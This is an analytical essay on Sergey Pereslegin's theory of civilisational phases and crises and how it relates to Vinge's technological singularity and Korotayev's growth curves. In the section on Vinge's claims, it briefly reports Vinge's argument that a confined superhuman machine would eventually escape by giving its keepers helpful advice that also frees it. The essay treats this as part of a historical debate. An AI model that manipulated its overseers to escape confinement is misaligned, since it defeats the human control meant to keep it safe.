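# Sergey Pereslegin on the technological singularity

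## Pereslegin's work and the idea of a singularity

Sergey Pereslegin is a Russian futurologist, a physicist by training, who also writes on military history and science fiction. He explains history as a series of long phases, each with its own way of producing what people live on, and expects a crisis at the end of each. The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technology, usually through machines more intelligent than people, changes the world so fast that earlier models of the future fail. Pereslegin places the present crisis in roughly the decades for which the best-known forecast of the singularity predicted superhuman machines, and artificial intelligence (AI) has a large part in both ideas. It is unclear whether he accepts the singularity, rejects it or describes something similar under another name, because no text has been found in which he discusses it by name.

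### Career and writings

Captions in the photo archive RIA Media Bank list Pereslegin as research director of the Sociosoft project and director of the Knowledge Management Center at the International Research Institute of Management Problems. They also describe him as, among other things, a physicist, sociologist, military historian, theoretician of science fiction and "publicist", which in Russian usage means a writer on public affairs. They call him a leading Russian futurologist, but event organisers often supply such wording, so it is weak evidence of his standing. One caption places him at a symposium called Inventing the Future, in a session on Russian futurology and cosmism, a Russian school of thought about humanity's destiny in space. Others place him at sessions on creating fantasy worlds and on space technology.

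His journal articles are mostly about strategy and government. Many appeared in *Economic Strategies*, the journal of the Institute for Economic Strategies (INES) in Moscow. Pereslegin (2017), for instance, discusses two Russian laws, one on strategic planning and one on local self-government. Under these laws, information flows down from the federal government and up from the municipalities, and the two flows meet at the regional level. Pereslegin proposes several schemes for fitting local strategies into the regional plan.

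The abstracts on INES's *Author page* for Pereslegin cover a wide range of subjects. One article treats all Russian legislation as big data. Another is about how states at war replace inadequate military and political leaders, with the First World War as the case. A 2021 article proposes measuring a country's military capability by its Olympic results, on the grounds that the same combination of material, demographic and cultural factors with will, fighting spirit and patriotism determines both success at the Games and the ability to wage war. This inference is bold, since two activities can depend on the same factors in very different proportions. It is also typical of Pereslegin, who tends to infer the condition of a whole society from something easy to observe.

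There is little evidence of how accurate the forecasts are. An abstract about a 2018 meeting of strategists at Ust-Kachka reports that Russian experts in the field see "a very high percentage of coincidences" between forecast and fact, but it gives no figure or list of predictions.

*Technological Order VI* is the article that comes closest to a general theory. In Russian economics, a technological order is a set of technologies that together dominate production. Pereslegin compares the term with his own "phase of development" and Marx's "mode of production", and finds that all three divide the history of civilisation into stages according to how people produce things. He argues that such a scheme belongs to the Marxist philosophy of history when applied to the past, but becomes politics when applied to the future, because anyone who defines the next stage also takes a side in a struggle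 over markets, and very likely in a war. On this view a forecast is partly a political act, whereas the singularity entered the discussion as an extrapolation from computer hardware.

### Vinge's essay of 1993

Discussions of the singularity usually start from an essay by Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. Vinge presented it in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre, and the magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version later that year as *The coming technological Singularity*. In the abstract, Vinge predicts that within thirty years people will have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards.

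Vinge listed four ways in which this might happen:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between a person and a computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

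Only the first of these is an AI project in the ordinary sense. Vinge called the networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought they were very likely the easier route, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in human beings and engineers would only have to build on the result.

Vinge based his date on hardware, because the first three routes depend in large part on faster computers, and computer speed had been rising along a remarkably steady curve. He knew of the writer Charles Platt's objection that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past thirty years. To avoid repeatedly postponing the deadline, Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised by an arrival before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years given in the abstract ended in 2023, but 2030 is still ahead.

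Vinge's argument for a singularity requires more than superhuman intelligence. It also relies on an idea from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In the 1960s Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Vinge added a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to try each variant out in the world. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials at far higher speed would be as great a departure from the human past as people are from other animals.

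Vinge defined the singularity by its effect on understanding: "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Vinge was not certain that the singularity would happen. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued against the possibility of machine minds, and Vinge took seriously the chance that they were right, or that a single neuron does far more computing than most researchers assumed. In that case, hardware would level off in the early 2000s because nobody would be able to automate the design work needed to improve it further. Computers would be very powerful, but there would be no runaway improvement. Vinge wrote that people would probably see a golden age, which would also be the end of progress. But he expected the singularity to come if it is possible at all, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage,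 and a country that bans the work leaves it to others.

### Three claims under one word

Vinge's essay combines three claims that other writers separate: that technological change keeps accelerating, that machines (or people joined to machines) will surpass human intelligence, and that nobody can predict beforehand what will follow. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and evidence for one may not support the rest.

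The acceleration claim is the oldest. Vinge quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with John von Neumann in the 1950s about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to them to be approaching a singularity in human history, beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Vinge noticed that superhuman machines are absent from the remark. He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

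In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function ceases to have a finite value, as 1/*x* does at *x* = 0. Steady exponential growth never reaches such a point, because a quantity that doubles every two years is finite on every date, however large it becomes. For a singularity in the strict sense, the doubling time itself has to shrink. If the first generation of machines takes one year to design its successor, the next half a year, the next a quarter, and so on, the total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which adds up to two years, so an unlimited number of improvements would fit into that time. Vinge did not do this sum, and no physical process could complete it. But his remark that machines would create still more intelligent machines "on a still-shorter time scale" describes a process of this kind, which is faster than the "exponential runaway" he also mentioned.

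The claim about superhuman intelligence does not depend on a long-term trend, since a single invention could make it true even in a century of slow change. It also leaves open what would happen next. The engineer Eric Drexler agreed with Vinge that superhuman intelligence was near and that it threatened the human position, but argued that people could confine such machines and use their results safely. Vinge thought confinement was hopeless because a machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them helpful advice that also allowed it to escape.

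Vinge supports the claim about prediction mainly by distinguishing two grades of superintelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind running very fast, while "strong superhumanity" is a mind of a better kind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. If it would not, people may be similarly unable to foresee what a strongly superhuman mind would do, however carefully they think. Vinge reported that science fiction writers had already run into this difficulty. They had once been able to set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now found "an opaque wall across the future" much closer to the present. Vinge still speculated about what lay beyond the wall, describing human-equivalent minds doing menial work inside larger ones and weighing the chances of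 human extinction in the same essay. Because he treated unpredictability as a matter of degree, it is harder to say when another forecaster disagrees with him.

Some Russian researchers use the word "singularity" but reject continued acceleration, one of the three claims Vinge combined. In an interview with IQ.HSE, the magazine of HSE University in Moscow, the social scientist Andrey Korotayev presented research that puts the technological singularity in 2106. According to Korotayev and colleagues, the high rate of technological growth is an illusion, the world is already slowing down, and the singularity will not be the summit of progress. Whether a writer uses the word is therefore weak evidence of which of the three claims that writer believes.

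### The 2023 paper

The fullest statement of Pereslegin's current views is a joint paper, *Сплетённый мир* ("The Interwoven World"), in which Ageev, Gromov and colleagues (2023) summarise a report they offered to the Club of Rome. The 24-page paper appeared in the proceedings of a conference on designing the future, which the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics held in Moscow in February 2023. The Club of Rome is an association of intellectuals best known for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which used a computer model of the world to argue that growth in population and industry would run up against the planet's limits.

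Pereslegin had already criticised the Club in a 2021 article, which INES lists as *The Limits That Choose Us*. He wrote that people in the second year of the coronavirus were living in a world the Club had designed. In his view, the Club had tried to limit reality when it might have expanded it. The 2023 paper is milder. Pereslegin and his co-authors accept the Club's general conclusion that human beings have brought on a mass extinction, but they dispute the mechanism and consider three other dangers more urgent: the crisis of the industrial phase, a crisis of scientific thinking, and a crisis of human society as a form of organisation, which they connect with AI.

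Six people signed the paper: A. I. Ageev, V. A. Gromov, N. M. Lukovnikova, S. B. Pereslegin, E. B. Pereslegina and S. Y. Shilov. Their names are in Russian alphabetical order, which doesn't show who wrote what. Ageev and Pereslegin share an affiliation, the management institute and INES; the others come from HSE University, two universities in St Petersburg and a small research group. Pereslegin's own articles help a little in identifying his ideas. The phases of development appear in *Technological Order VI*, and an abstract titled *Cognitive Limits of Scientific Thinking* already contains the argument that no single mind can hold all of science. The paper also treats AI as a challenge comparable to death, but none of the abstracts that INES lists does, so it is less safe to read this as Pereslegin's personal view.

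The word *сингулярность* ("singularity") does not occur in the paper. The closest concept is the "event horizon", a term borrowed from the physics of black holes. Pereslegin and his co-authors list it as one of the distinguishing marks of "spheres", a class of complex objects whose inner structure is closed to empirical observation. In physics, an event horizon is the boundary from behind which no signal escapes, and standard theory places a singularity inside it, but they borrow only the horizon. They use it to describe a limit on what an observer can see in an object, not a date in the future.

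Pereslegin and his co-authors almost certainly knew the term. The publisher AST released Vinge's essay in Russian in 2019, in a collection titled *Сингулярность*, and Gromov is affiliated with the same university as Korotayev's laboratory. Russian scholars have continued to use the word since. HSE University's catalogue, for example, includes an article called *Мир стоит на пороге эпохи технологической сингулярности* ("The world stands on the threshold of the era of technological singularity"). Pereslegin and his co-authors may have avoided the word on purpose, or they may have had no use for it in a paper addressed to the Club of Rome.

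No lecture, interview or book passage in which Pereslegin uses the word has turned up either, although one may well exist in so large a body of work. In the Finnish blog post *Sergei Pereslegin ja siirtymä suljettuun maailmaan*, Siira reports that Pereslegin strongly doubts machines of the present type could ever match human intelligence. Siira cites no source for this second-hand account, so it carries less weight than the signed paper. Pereslegin's position on the singularity therefore has to be inferred, chiefly from what he and his co-authors wrote about growth, machine intelligence and the limits of knowledge.

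## The theory of phases and the barrier between them

Pereslegin assigns artificial intelligence to a stage of history that has barely begun, and he expects the present economy to break down before that stage can support anyone. Vinge, by contrast, expected faster computers to lead directly to superhuman machines. If history follows Pereslegin's pattern, technological growth is unlikely to continue smoothly into a singularity.

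### The five phases

Pereslegin and his co-authors compare a phase of development to a geological eon, the largest division of the Earth's past. They list five phases, counting the origin of society as the first, and assign one or two technological orders to each of the other four.

| Phase | How people live | Technological orders |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of society | *Homo sapiens* emerges as a species and forms societies | None |
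| Archaic | Hunting and gathering, with ranged weapons | I: making, reproducing and storing tools |
| Traditional | Crops, livestock and trade; metal tools replace stone ones | II and III: the farming cycle, simple machines, and complex machines driven by muscle, water and wind |
| Industrial | Engines, factories, mechanical transport and artificial materials | IV and V |
| Cognitive | AI, human-machine systems, robotics, 3D printing, "smart" materials and designed ecosystems | VI and VII |

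In the first phase people begin to acquire information, pass it on, distribute it, and turn it into food and other resources, as every later society also does. Pereslegin and his co-authors call a society viewed in terms of these four activities a "sociosystem". Human power over nature grows with each phase. Hunters reach the top of every food chain they enter, farmers reshape ecosystems to suit themselves, industrial societies destroy and create ecosystems, and people in the cognitive phase would design them to order.

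*Краткие материалы экспертного сообщества «Усть-Качка» за 2020-2022 гг.*, a collection of strategy papers by the Ust-Kachka group edited by Zolotaryov, Pereslegin and Bylinkina (2023), describes technological orders more fully. Each new order brings new basic materials, engines, management methods and energy sources, which run from wood through coal, oil and uranium to nuclear fusion. The fifth order was "virtual" and belonged to financiers, programmers and public relations people. The sixth is a "physical economy" with augmented reality, and it needs engineers above all. According to the collection, Russia could lose its programmers without harming its chances in the new order, but not its engineers in biotechnology, new materials, aerospace, photonics and nuclear power. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which lists AI first among the things that define the cognitive phase.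 However, the collection draws on talks by nineteen experts, so the low opinion of programmers may not be Pereslegin's.

Another difficulty is that the orders, as the 2023 paper numbers them, have no standard length, so nobody can work out from the scheme when the sixth should begin or end. Siira traces Pereslegin's model to the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev, who described economic cycles of about 40 to 60 years. Three centuries of industry would contain five to seven such cycles, but the 2023 paper assigns only two orders to the industrial phase and one to the whole archaic phase.

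### The phase barrier

A change of phase is dangerous because the old means of living fail before the new ones work. This gap is the phase barrier, which Pereslegin and his co-authors describe as a "potential barrier". In physics, a potential barrier is a hill of energy that an object must climb to settle in a new position. An object without enough energy rolls back to where it started.

Their example is the end of the archaic phase. The climate changed, and hunters with ranged weapons destroyed the ecosystems that fed them. The returns from hunting fell sharply and famine began. Farming did not become productive enough to support a society until much later.

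The barrier explains this case better than it explains the start of the industrial phase. Pereslegin and his co-authors hold that the crisis of the fourteenth century, the century of the Black Death, ended in the transition to industry. But European farming survived that crisis and fed the continent for the four centuries before steam engines came into general use, and industrial societies still depend on it. People added the new means of living to the old ones. The industrial transition is the more recent of the two completed ones, so it is a reason to doubt that the next must involve a gap.

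Pereslegin and his co-authors expect AI, robots and a digital economy, the technologies of the coming phase, to have very limited success in overcoming present difficulties, and they expect that success to cause secondary crises. This fits the idea of a barrier, since the new technologies would already exist but could not yet sustain the economy. However, they presented the paper in February 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

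### How a crisis unfolds

In this theory, every social crisis follows the same course, beginning in prosperity. Trade expands until it fills all the space that the transport of the time can reach. Pereslegin and his co-authors call this globalization, whatever the century, and treat it as a sign that a crisis is near. Each region specialises, so it depends on safe routes to all the others. National elites become international. They convert food, energy and means of production into luxuries, which collect in very few hands, and social tension rises.

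The first shock can be almost anything, such as a war, a political conflict, a bad climate, or a failure of transport or the economy. The elites are used to stability and do not take the shock seriously. Their small reserves, especially of food, soon run out, and the elites then lose all influence over events. Revolts destroy what remains of law and social ties, and marginal groups take power. People from the periphery displace the population of the centre, which the paper calls "ethnic degradation". Finally, society loses key technologies.

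All this takes between a few years and a few generations. A dark age follows, usually lasting 300 to 400 years but sometimes much shorter. Recovery always begins when civilisation expands beyond the limits of the previous globalisation. Pereslegin and his co-authors give three cases: Greek colonisation after the Bronze Age collapse, the settlement of Western Europe after the fall of the ancient world, and the voyages of discovery after the fourteenth century.

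Their own dates only loosely support the usual length of a dark age. They place the three crises 3,100, 1,600 and 700 years ago, or roughly 1100 BC, AD 400 and AD 1300. They date Greek colonisation to the tenth to eighth centuries BC, one to four centuries after the first crisis. The settlement of Europe, in the eighth to tenth centuries AD, came about three to six centuries after the second. Columbus sailed less than two centuries after the third. The last case also lacks other parts of the pattern. It is hard to name a key technology that Europe lost after the Black Death, and Gutenberg was printing books about a century later.

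A crisis does not have to lead to a new phase. Around the twelfth century BC, the palace states of the eastern Mediterranean collapsed within a few generations. Pereslegin and his co-authors point out that classical antiquity later belonged to the same phase and the same technological order as the world before the collapse. Even the change from bronze to iron had begun before the collapse and took centuries more to complete. The later crisis of antiquity also ended with a return to farming society. On this reckoning, two of the four completed crises led to a new phase (the one that ended the archaic phase and the one in the fourteenth century), and two ended in a return to the old one. Four cases are too few to estimate the odds of either outcome for the fifth.

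### The present crisis

Pereslegin and his co-authors draw the current crisis as a curve showing the level of civilisation over time. They prefer to measure this level by combining the standard of living, the quality of life and the meaning of life. They note that the three quantities must be made dimensionless first, but they suggest no way to measure the meaning of life, so the curve is a sketch rather than a plot of data.

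After the Second World War, in their account, society developed by mastering more and more energy, with jet aircraft, space flight and plans for a Moon landing. The first period of instability lasted from the Six-Day War in 1967 to the Yom Kippur War in 1973. In those years guided missiles began to displace tanks and aircraft as the decisive weapons, astronauts landed on the Moon, supersonic airliners made their first flights, and natural and industrial disasters became more frequent. An energy crisis followed, ocean liners and supersonic passenger flight declined, and space exploration slowed. Governments and scientists turned from technological growth to ecology and "sustainable development".

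The personal computer, the internet and mobile phones then brought a different kind of growth. Pereslegin and his co-authors consider this important because elements of the cognitive phase appeared inside industrial society, which they think makes the coming crisis "constructive". This weakens the comparison with the starving hunters, since part of the new economy existed decades before the predicted collapse.

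The second period of instability began in 2001, with the attacks on the World Trade Center and a crisis in the innovative sector of the economy. Tension then rose in every region, and sanctions began to replace globalization. In 2020 the pandemic cut the curve off, because governments suspended many constitutional rights and the quality of life fell sharply. Pereslegin and his co-authors write that this was, "by all appearances", the "point of no return". As evidence, they describe tourism as practically destroyed and cite damage to aviation, but both had returned to about their 2019 volume by 2024.

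If the pattern holds, the way out is expansion into new territory. Because globalization now covers the whole Earth, Pereslegin and his co-authors expect people to expand into space or, less probably, onto the ocean floor. They also see serious grounds for thinking that settlers there would replace hierarchy and exploitation with self-organisation. But the earlier expansions were much easier. Greek colonists could farm their new land with the tools they already had, whereas settlers in space could not feed themselves without very advanced technology. If the crisis destroys key technologies, as the theory predicts, people may lose the means to expand.

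The Ust-Kachka collection describes a narrower crisis than the 2023 paper does. Zolotaryov and colleagues call it the "systemic (phase) crisis" of the Anglo-Saxon West and compare it to the fall of Rome or of feudal Europe. They predict that three to five of twelve potential regions will become separate civilisations and that the rest will become "grey lands" that supply minerals and people. In their view, Russia can still choose to be one of the civilisations. In the 2023 paper, the crisis covers the whole planet and no country can avoid it. Pereslegin put his name to both texts within about two months, though they imply different things about who will be able to continue technological development.

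### Forecasts with dates

The 2023 paper gives no date for the end of the crisis. Siira reports that Pereslegin expects the transition to last the typical 20 to 22 years, until about 2042. If no new "engines of civilisation" appear, such as great explorers, a new Thomas Aquinas or a new Joan of Arc, the transition could take eight generations, or nearly 200 years. No Russian text with these figures has turned up, so the forecast is second-hand.

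The figures are barely compatible with the paper. Counting back 22 years from 2042 gives 2020, the supposed point of no return. Two decades would be enough for the violent part of a crisis, which can last from a few years to a few generations, but would leave no time for a dark age. The pessimistic figure is also shorter than the usual 300 to 400 years. In Siira's version, the outcome depends on a few exceptional people, who are not in the paper's list of steps.

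Siira also attributes to Pereslegin a warning of famine that could kill four to five billion people, more than half of everyone alive, but gives no date or calculation for the figure. According to the argument, green energy policy has left less energy for making fertiliser, and the culling of livestock has reduced the supply of manure. The warning applies the phase barrier to the present, with the old way of producing food failing before a new one is ready.

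Other comparisons suggest a smaller crisis. Goble (2020) reported in *Current Crisis Pushing Russia toward Mussolini-Style Fascism, Pereslegin Says* that in July 2020 Pereslegin likened that year's economic crisis to the Great Depression. He expected it to push many countries, this time including Russia, towards a Mussolini-style "corporate state". The Depression lasted about a decade and left the industrial phase intact. A forecaster who compares the same events with both the 1930s and the fall of Rome can claim success under very different outcomes.

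Pereslegin's associates offer the clearest test of the theory. Zolotaryov (2026), in *Макрорегиональный мир и Россия* ("The macro-regional world and Russia"), writes that forecasters call a coming global war "War-2032/34". It is supposed to follow smaller wars over resources, among which Zolotaryov counts those in Ukraine and Iran. This can be checked by the end of 2034. But Pereslegin did not write the article, which draws on the Ust-Kachka group's materials, and a global war could break out for reasons unrelated to phases.

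### The prediction of 2001

Pereslegin and his co-authors claim one successful prediction. They write that the hypothesis of a post-industrial phase crisis dates from spring 2001 and that it predicted the crisis's two opening events: a crisis of the dot-com companies and a sharp change in the character of terrorist war.

The first was no longer a prediction by then, because the Nasdaq index, which included many internet companies, had peaked in March 2000 and lost more than half its value by spring 2001. The second would be impressive, because the attacks of 11 September came a few months later, but how impressive depends on the original wording. A forecast of mass attacks on American cities would be far more impressive than a remark that terrorism was about to change. The 2001 text has not been found, and the four works in the paper's bibliography do not include it. The claim therefore rests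 on the word of people who made it 22 years later, knowing what had happened.

The dates of the two unstable periods raise a similar doubt. Pereslegin and his co-authors say they found the limits of the first by analysing series of events, and that two wars mark these limits "conveniently", but they do not explain how they chose the events. Someone who preferred the years from 1956 to 1962 could cite the Suez crisis, the first satellite, the first man in space and the Cuban missile crisis. The collapse of the Soviet Union, arguably the largest political breakdown of the late twentieth century, falls between the two periods, where the curve should be calm. Siira looks for the roots of the transition in the financial crisis of 2008 and the tensions of the 2010s, which gives the transition yet another starting point. So much freedom in choosing dates makes it easy to fit the pattern to almost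 any half-century.

### Scenarios and laws

Pereslegin and his co-authors answer the demand for exact predictions by distinguishing objects, which obey laws, from systems, which have goals and behaviour of their own. A system can develop along a limited number of scenarios. Each has a fixed course, but which one the system will follow remains open. On this view, a forecaster should list the scenarios and find the points where they divide, and a single unexpected turn does not refute the theory.

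This is a reasonable way to think about history, and it can still be tested. If the list of scenarios is complete, an outcome not on it counts against the theory. Such outcomes include a globalized economy that lasts for centuries without collapsing, a recovery without new territory, or a cognitive economy that takes over while the industrial one still works. The first is of little practical use as a test because the theory doesn't limit how long a globalized world can last before its crisis. The third could be visible within decades.

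The Ust-Kachka group applies a stricter standard to its rivals. Zolotaryov and colleagues say that a 2030 forecast by IMEMO, a Moscow institute that studies the world economy, was not strategic because it did not identify qualitative changes or the forks between scenarios. The 2023 paper describes many qualitative changes, but its only fork is between a new phase and the old one, and it doesn't specify when or how societies will reach that fork.

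Pereslegin and his co-authors also go beyond scenarios in their conclusion. They write that people today are "doomed" to see the end of the present period of rapid growth, and that the catastrophe will certainly end with humanity reassembled into more complex structures. These claims rule out both continued growth and a lasting return to the old level, although their own account of the Bronze Age collapse describes such a return. They also argue that humanity has outgrown the sociosystem, and that treating it as a system is now an unacceptable simplification. If that is true, the crises of earlier sociosystems are a poor guide to the present one.

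## Whether acceleration leads to a singularity

Pereslegin and his co-authors agree with most singularity theorists that change has been speeding up, but they expect the acceleration to end in collapse. They write that human development has never been exponential and never will be, whether in population, technology or knowledge. If they are right, forecasts that extrapolate recent growth rely on a short, unusual period of history.

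### The J-epoch argument

Their argument has six steps:

1. Evolution, both biological and social, moves through crises and is never stable for long.
2. The crises come at shorter and shorter intervals.
3. Exponential growth occurs only in J-epochs, which may last for centuries but are very short compared with the age of the human species.
4. Every J-epoch ends in globalization and then a social catastrophe, which also damages culture, technology and population.
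5. The present J-epoch began more than three hundred years ago and is now ending.
6. After the catastrophe, humanity reassembles into more complex structures.

The letter J probably comes from ecology, where a J-shaped curve represents a population that grows exponentially until it exhausts its resources and crashes.

In the fossil record of the last 550 million years, Pereslegin and his co-authors find an evolutionary crisis about every 50 to 60 million years, roughly a tenth of the earlier interval. They date modern humans to about 200,000 years ago and calculate an average of one crisis every 30,000 years for them. Since the first civilisations, they say, the interval has fallen to a thousand years or less.

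The argument depends mostly on its least supported claim, that every J-epoch ends in catastrophe. Pereslegin and his co-authors describe how trade spread before the earlier collapses but give no growth rates for those periods. Europe's population roughly doubled in the three centuries before the Black Death, while the world's has grown more than tenfold since 1700, and output has grown far more. It is not obvious that the two booms belong to the same class, or that the second must end as the first did.

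Pereslegin and his co-authors also write that the coming catastrophe will not stand out much beside those of the Bronze Age, antiquity and the Middle Ages, because humanity is still near the start of its path and has met only its first, minor problems. Vinge, by contrast, expected a change as great as the appearance of human beings.

### Extending the series of crises

The 2023 paper lists seven crises in the history of *Homo sapiens*. The gaps in the last column follow from its dates.

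| Crisis | Years ago | Years until the next crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Eruption of the Toba volcano | 73,500 | 60,800 |
| Mesolithic catastrophe | 12,700 | 7,700 |
| "Cambrian explosion of civilisation" | 5,000 | 1,900 |
| Bronze Age collapse | 3,100 | 1,500 |
| End of antiquity | 1,600 | 900 |
| Fourteenth century | 700 | 700 |
| Present crisis | 0 | – |

Pereslegin and his co-authors do not extend this series into the future, so the following calculation is not theirs. The last four gaps shrink from 1,900 years to 700, so each is on average about 0.72 times as long as the one before. If this continued, the next gaps would last about 500, 360 and 260 years. All the future gaps would add up to 700 × 0.72 / (1 − 0.72), or about 1,800 years, so the crises would converge on about AD 3800.

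A point where infinitely many crises meet is a singularity in the mathematical sense, but this one is very far from the present century. For it to fall before 2100, each gap between crises would have to be about a tenth as long as the one before. Even the steepest drop in the list, from 60,800 years to 7,700, leaves a gap about an eighth as long.

The theory itself also rules out such a point. The third future gap between crises would be shorter than a typical dark age, so a society would have no time to recover from one crisis before the next began. Crises can come faster for a while, but eventually the gaps must stop shrinking or the pattern must change.

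The result depends heavily on which events are counted. Using all six gaps brings the meeting point forward to about AD 2500. So does leaving out the "Cambrian explosion of civilisation", whose place in the list is doubtful because it was the rise of states, writing and social classes in several regions at about the same time, not a collapse. Many historians also speak of a general crisis in the seventeenth century, with widespread war, famine and revolt. Adding this crisis at 1650 makes the last two gaps about 330 and 370 years, and the acceleration disappears.

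Recent crises are also much better documented than ancient ones. A famine that destroyed half the societies of a continent 40,000 years ago might have left no recognisable trace. Even if crises had always come at a constant rate, a list compiled today would probably show them getting closer together.

### Curves that point to the 2020s

Other Russian scholars have fitted curves to similar lists and found singularities within a few years of the present. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev 2018) analyses two of these lists. The forecaster Theodore Modis compiled the first, which runs from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who made the singularity widely known, used it in a 2005 book. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled the second, which starts with the origin of life.

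Korotayev first turned each interval into a rate. If the next great change came 1,000 years later, the rate was one thousandth of a change per year. Then Korotayev looked for the curve that best matched the rates and found

*y* = *C* / (*t*\* − *t*),

where *y* is the rate in year *t*, *C* is a constant close to 2, and *t*\* is the year in which the rate becomes infinite. The best value of *t*\* was 2029 for Modis's list and 2027 for Panov's. With 2029, the formula gives one great change per thousand years around AD 29 and one per century around 1829.

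This growth is hyperbolic, which is faster than exponential. Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for calling it exponential, since an exponential curve has no singularity. This distinction also weakens the 2023 paper's conclusion. Pereslegin and his co-authors may be right that human development as a whole was never exponential, but they do not discuss the possibility that it was faster than exponential.

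Panov's list is close to theirs for most of human history. Between the end of the Ice Age and about 1500 it has five turning points: farming, the first cities, the empires and new philosophies of the first millennium BC, the beginning of the Middle Ages and the beginning of the modern period. Each corresponds to a crisis in the 2023 paper, usually with a somewhat later date. The lists differ after 1500, when Panov adds the spread of steam and electricity in the 1830s and the information revolution of 1950. Pereslegin and his co-authors place both inside a single J-epoch.

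Those two events account for most of the difference in the dates. If 1835 and 1950 replace the present crisis in Pereslegin's list, the last four gaps are about 1,500, 900, 510 and 115 years. The calculation that gave AD 3800 then gives about 2035. Whether the series points to this century or a remote one therefore depends largely on whether the industrial age counts as one event or several. The 2023 paper is inconsistent on this. It says that changes of technological order are as critical as changes of phase, yet the list of crises omits the change of order within the industrial age.

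Korotayev thinks the curves point to a slowdown, not a take-off. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that world population from AD 1 to 1958 followed the same kind of curve, with a singularity on 13 November 2026. They meant only that the old pattern could not last, not that the population would become infinite. The pattern began to fail in the early 1970s, and the date has now passed with a little over eight billion people on Earth. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev (2025) repeats the analysis and reads the singularities of 2027 and 2029 in the same way, as signs of a long slowdown that began decades earlier.

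Korotayev dates the turning point for both population and world output to 1973, the last year of Pereslegin's first period of instability. The two agree closely on when the change began, but Korotayev describes a gradual slowdown, while Pereslegin expects a collapse. For population, the evidence favours Korotayev. Growth has slowed for half a century, mostly because families chose to have fewer children. The J-curve is bending into an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, without the catastrophe that Pereslegin and his co-authors say always follows.

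Von Foerster's curve is also a reason to doubt that the earlier collapses mattered much in the long run. From 1000 to 1970 it accounts for 99.6 per cent of the variation in estimated world population, though it makes no allowance for the Black Death. This measure favours the curve, because the growth of the last two centuries far exceeds any medieval loss. But the loss from the Black Death was temporary, and growth later resumed faster than before.

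There are good reasons not to trust the curves of great changes too far. Korotayev says he has many complaints about how Modis and Panov chose, described and dated their events. He took the lists seriously only because the two had worked independently, with entirely different sources, and arrived at almost the same equation. Their agreement is less surprising if both knew the recent past in more detail than the distant past. Such a list will usually seem to converge near the date when someone compiles it. The American historian Henry Adams did a similar calculation in 1909 and obtained 1921 in one version and 2025 in another. Panov's method gave 2004, and Sergey Grinchenko, working in 2001, found a singularity in 1981.

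Some scholars take the curve literally. Nazaretyan calls the singularity a riddle in *Середина XXI века* ("The middle of the twenty-first century"), and elsewhere says the curve becomes vertical around the middle of the century, when the intervals between great changes vanish. Korotayev replies that Panov's calculation gave no such date and that Panov later studied the slowdown of scientific and technological growth.

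### The Meillassoux number

Pereslegin and his co-authors have a second reason for expecting slow change. They measure the complexity of anything, from a crystal to a planet, by its Meillassoux number, *Q*. The name presumably refers to the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux, who described matter, life and thought as three successive leaps. Empty space has a *Q* of 0, dead matter 1, living matter 2 and human reason 3. Things that show some but not all signs of the next level get fractional values. A crystal is slightly above 1 because it feeds and grows, and bees are slightly above 2 because they have some features of intelligence.

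On this view, all evolution is an increase in *Q*, either on average or in the most complex part of a whole. A sharp increase always produces the same curve: a rapid rise, a pointed peak, a steep fall and a new rise. This gives the J-epoch argument a general basis, because it makes collapse the normal result of a leap in complexity.

According to the 2023 paper, *Q* has risen by 0.3 to 0.4 over the five thousand years of civilisation. The next form of society, the "sophiosphere", needs a *Q* above 4. Its basic emotion would be curiosity, whereas Pereslegin and his co-authors hold that every society so far has been built on fear, first of violent death and then of hunger. Production would more or less run itself, and people would live mainly for knowledge. Beyond the sophiosphere they imagine a stage based on love, in which minds think and create on the scale of the universe, but say nothing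 can yet be known about its properties.

They expect the change to the sophiosphere to take thousands of years, which is consistent with their figures. If *Q* was 3 when civilisation began, it is now 3.3 to 3.4, and at the same rate it would reach 4 in roughly another 7,500 to 12,000 years. But nothing in the figures suggests that the rate will stay constant. Life took about four billion years to raise *Q* from 2 to 3, and the increase since the first cities has been more than 200,000 times as fast. A further acceleration could shorten the remaining time from millennia to decades.

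It is doubtful that *Q* can be measured. To give a society a value of 3.35, one would need a list of the features that separate level 3 from level 4, a weight for each feature and a way to tell whether it is present. Pereslegin and his co-authors provide none of these, and they do not explain how they obtained 0.3 to 0.4. The whole numbers rank matter, life and reason, but the distance from matter to life may not equal the distance from life to reason, so it makes little sense to average the numbers or calculate a rate from them.

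Pereslegin and his co-authors do not say what *Q* a machine has or could have, and this omission matters even more for the question of a singularity. They allow that, in theory, a mass extinction could include human beings if a more efficient ecosystem arose with a *Q* of 3 or more and no place for *Homo sapiens*. This is the closest the paper comes to Vinge's prediction that the human era will end. If machines could form part of such an ecosystem, the time human societies need to reach a *Q* of 4 would be a poor guide to when it might appear.

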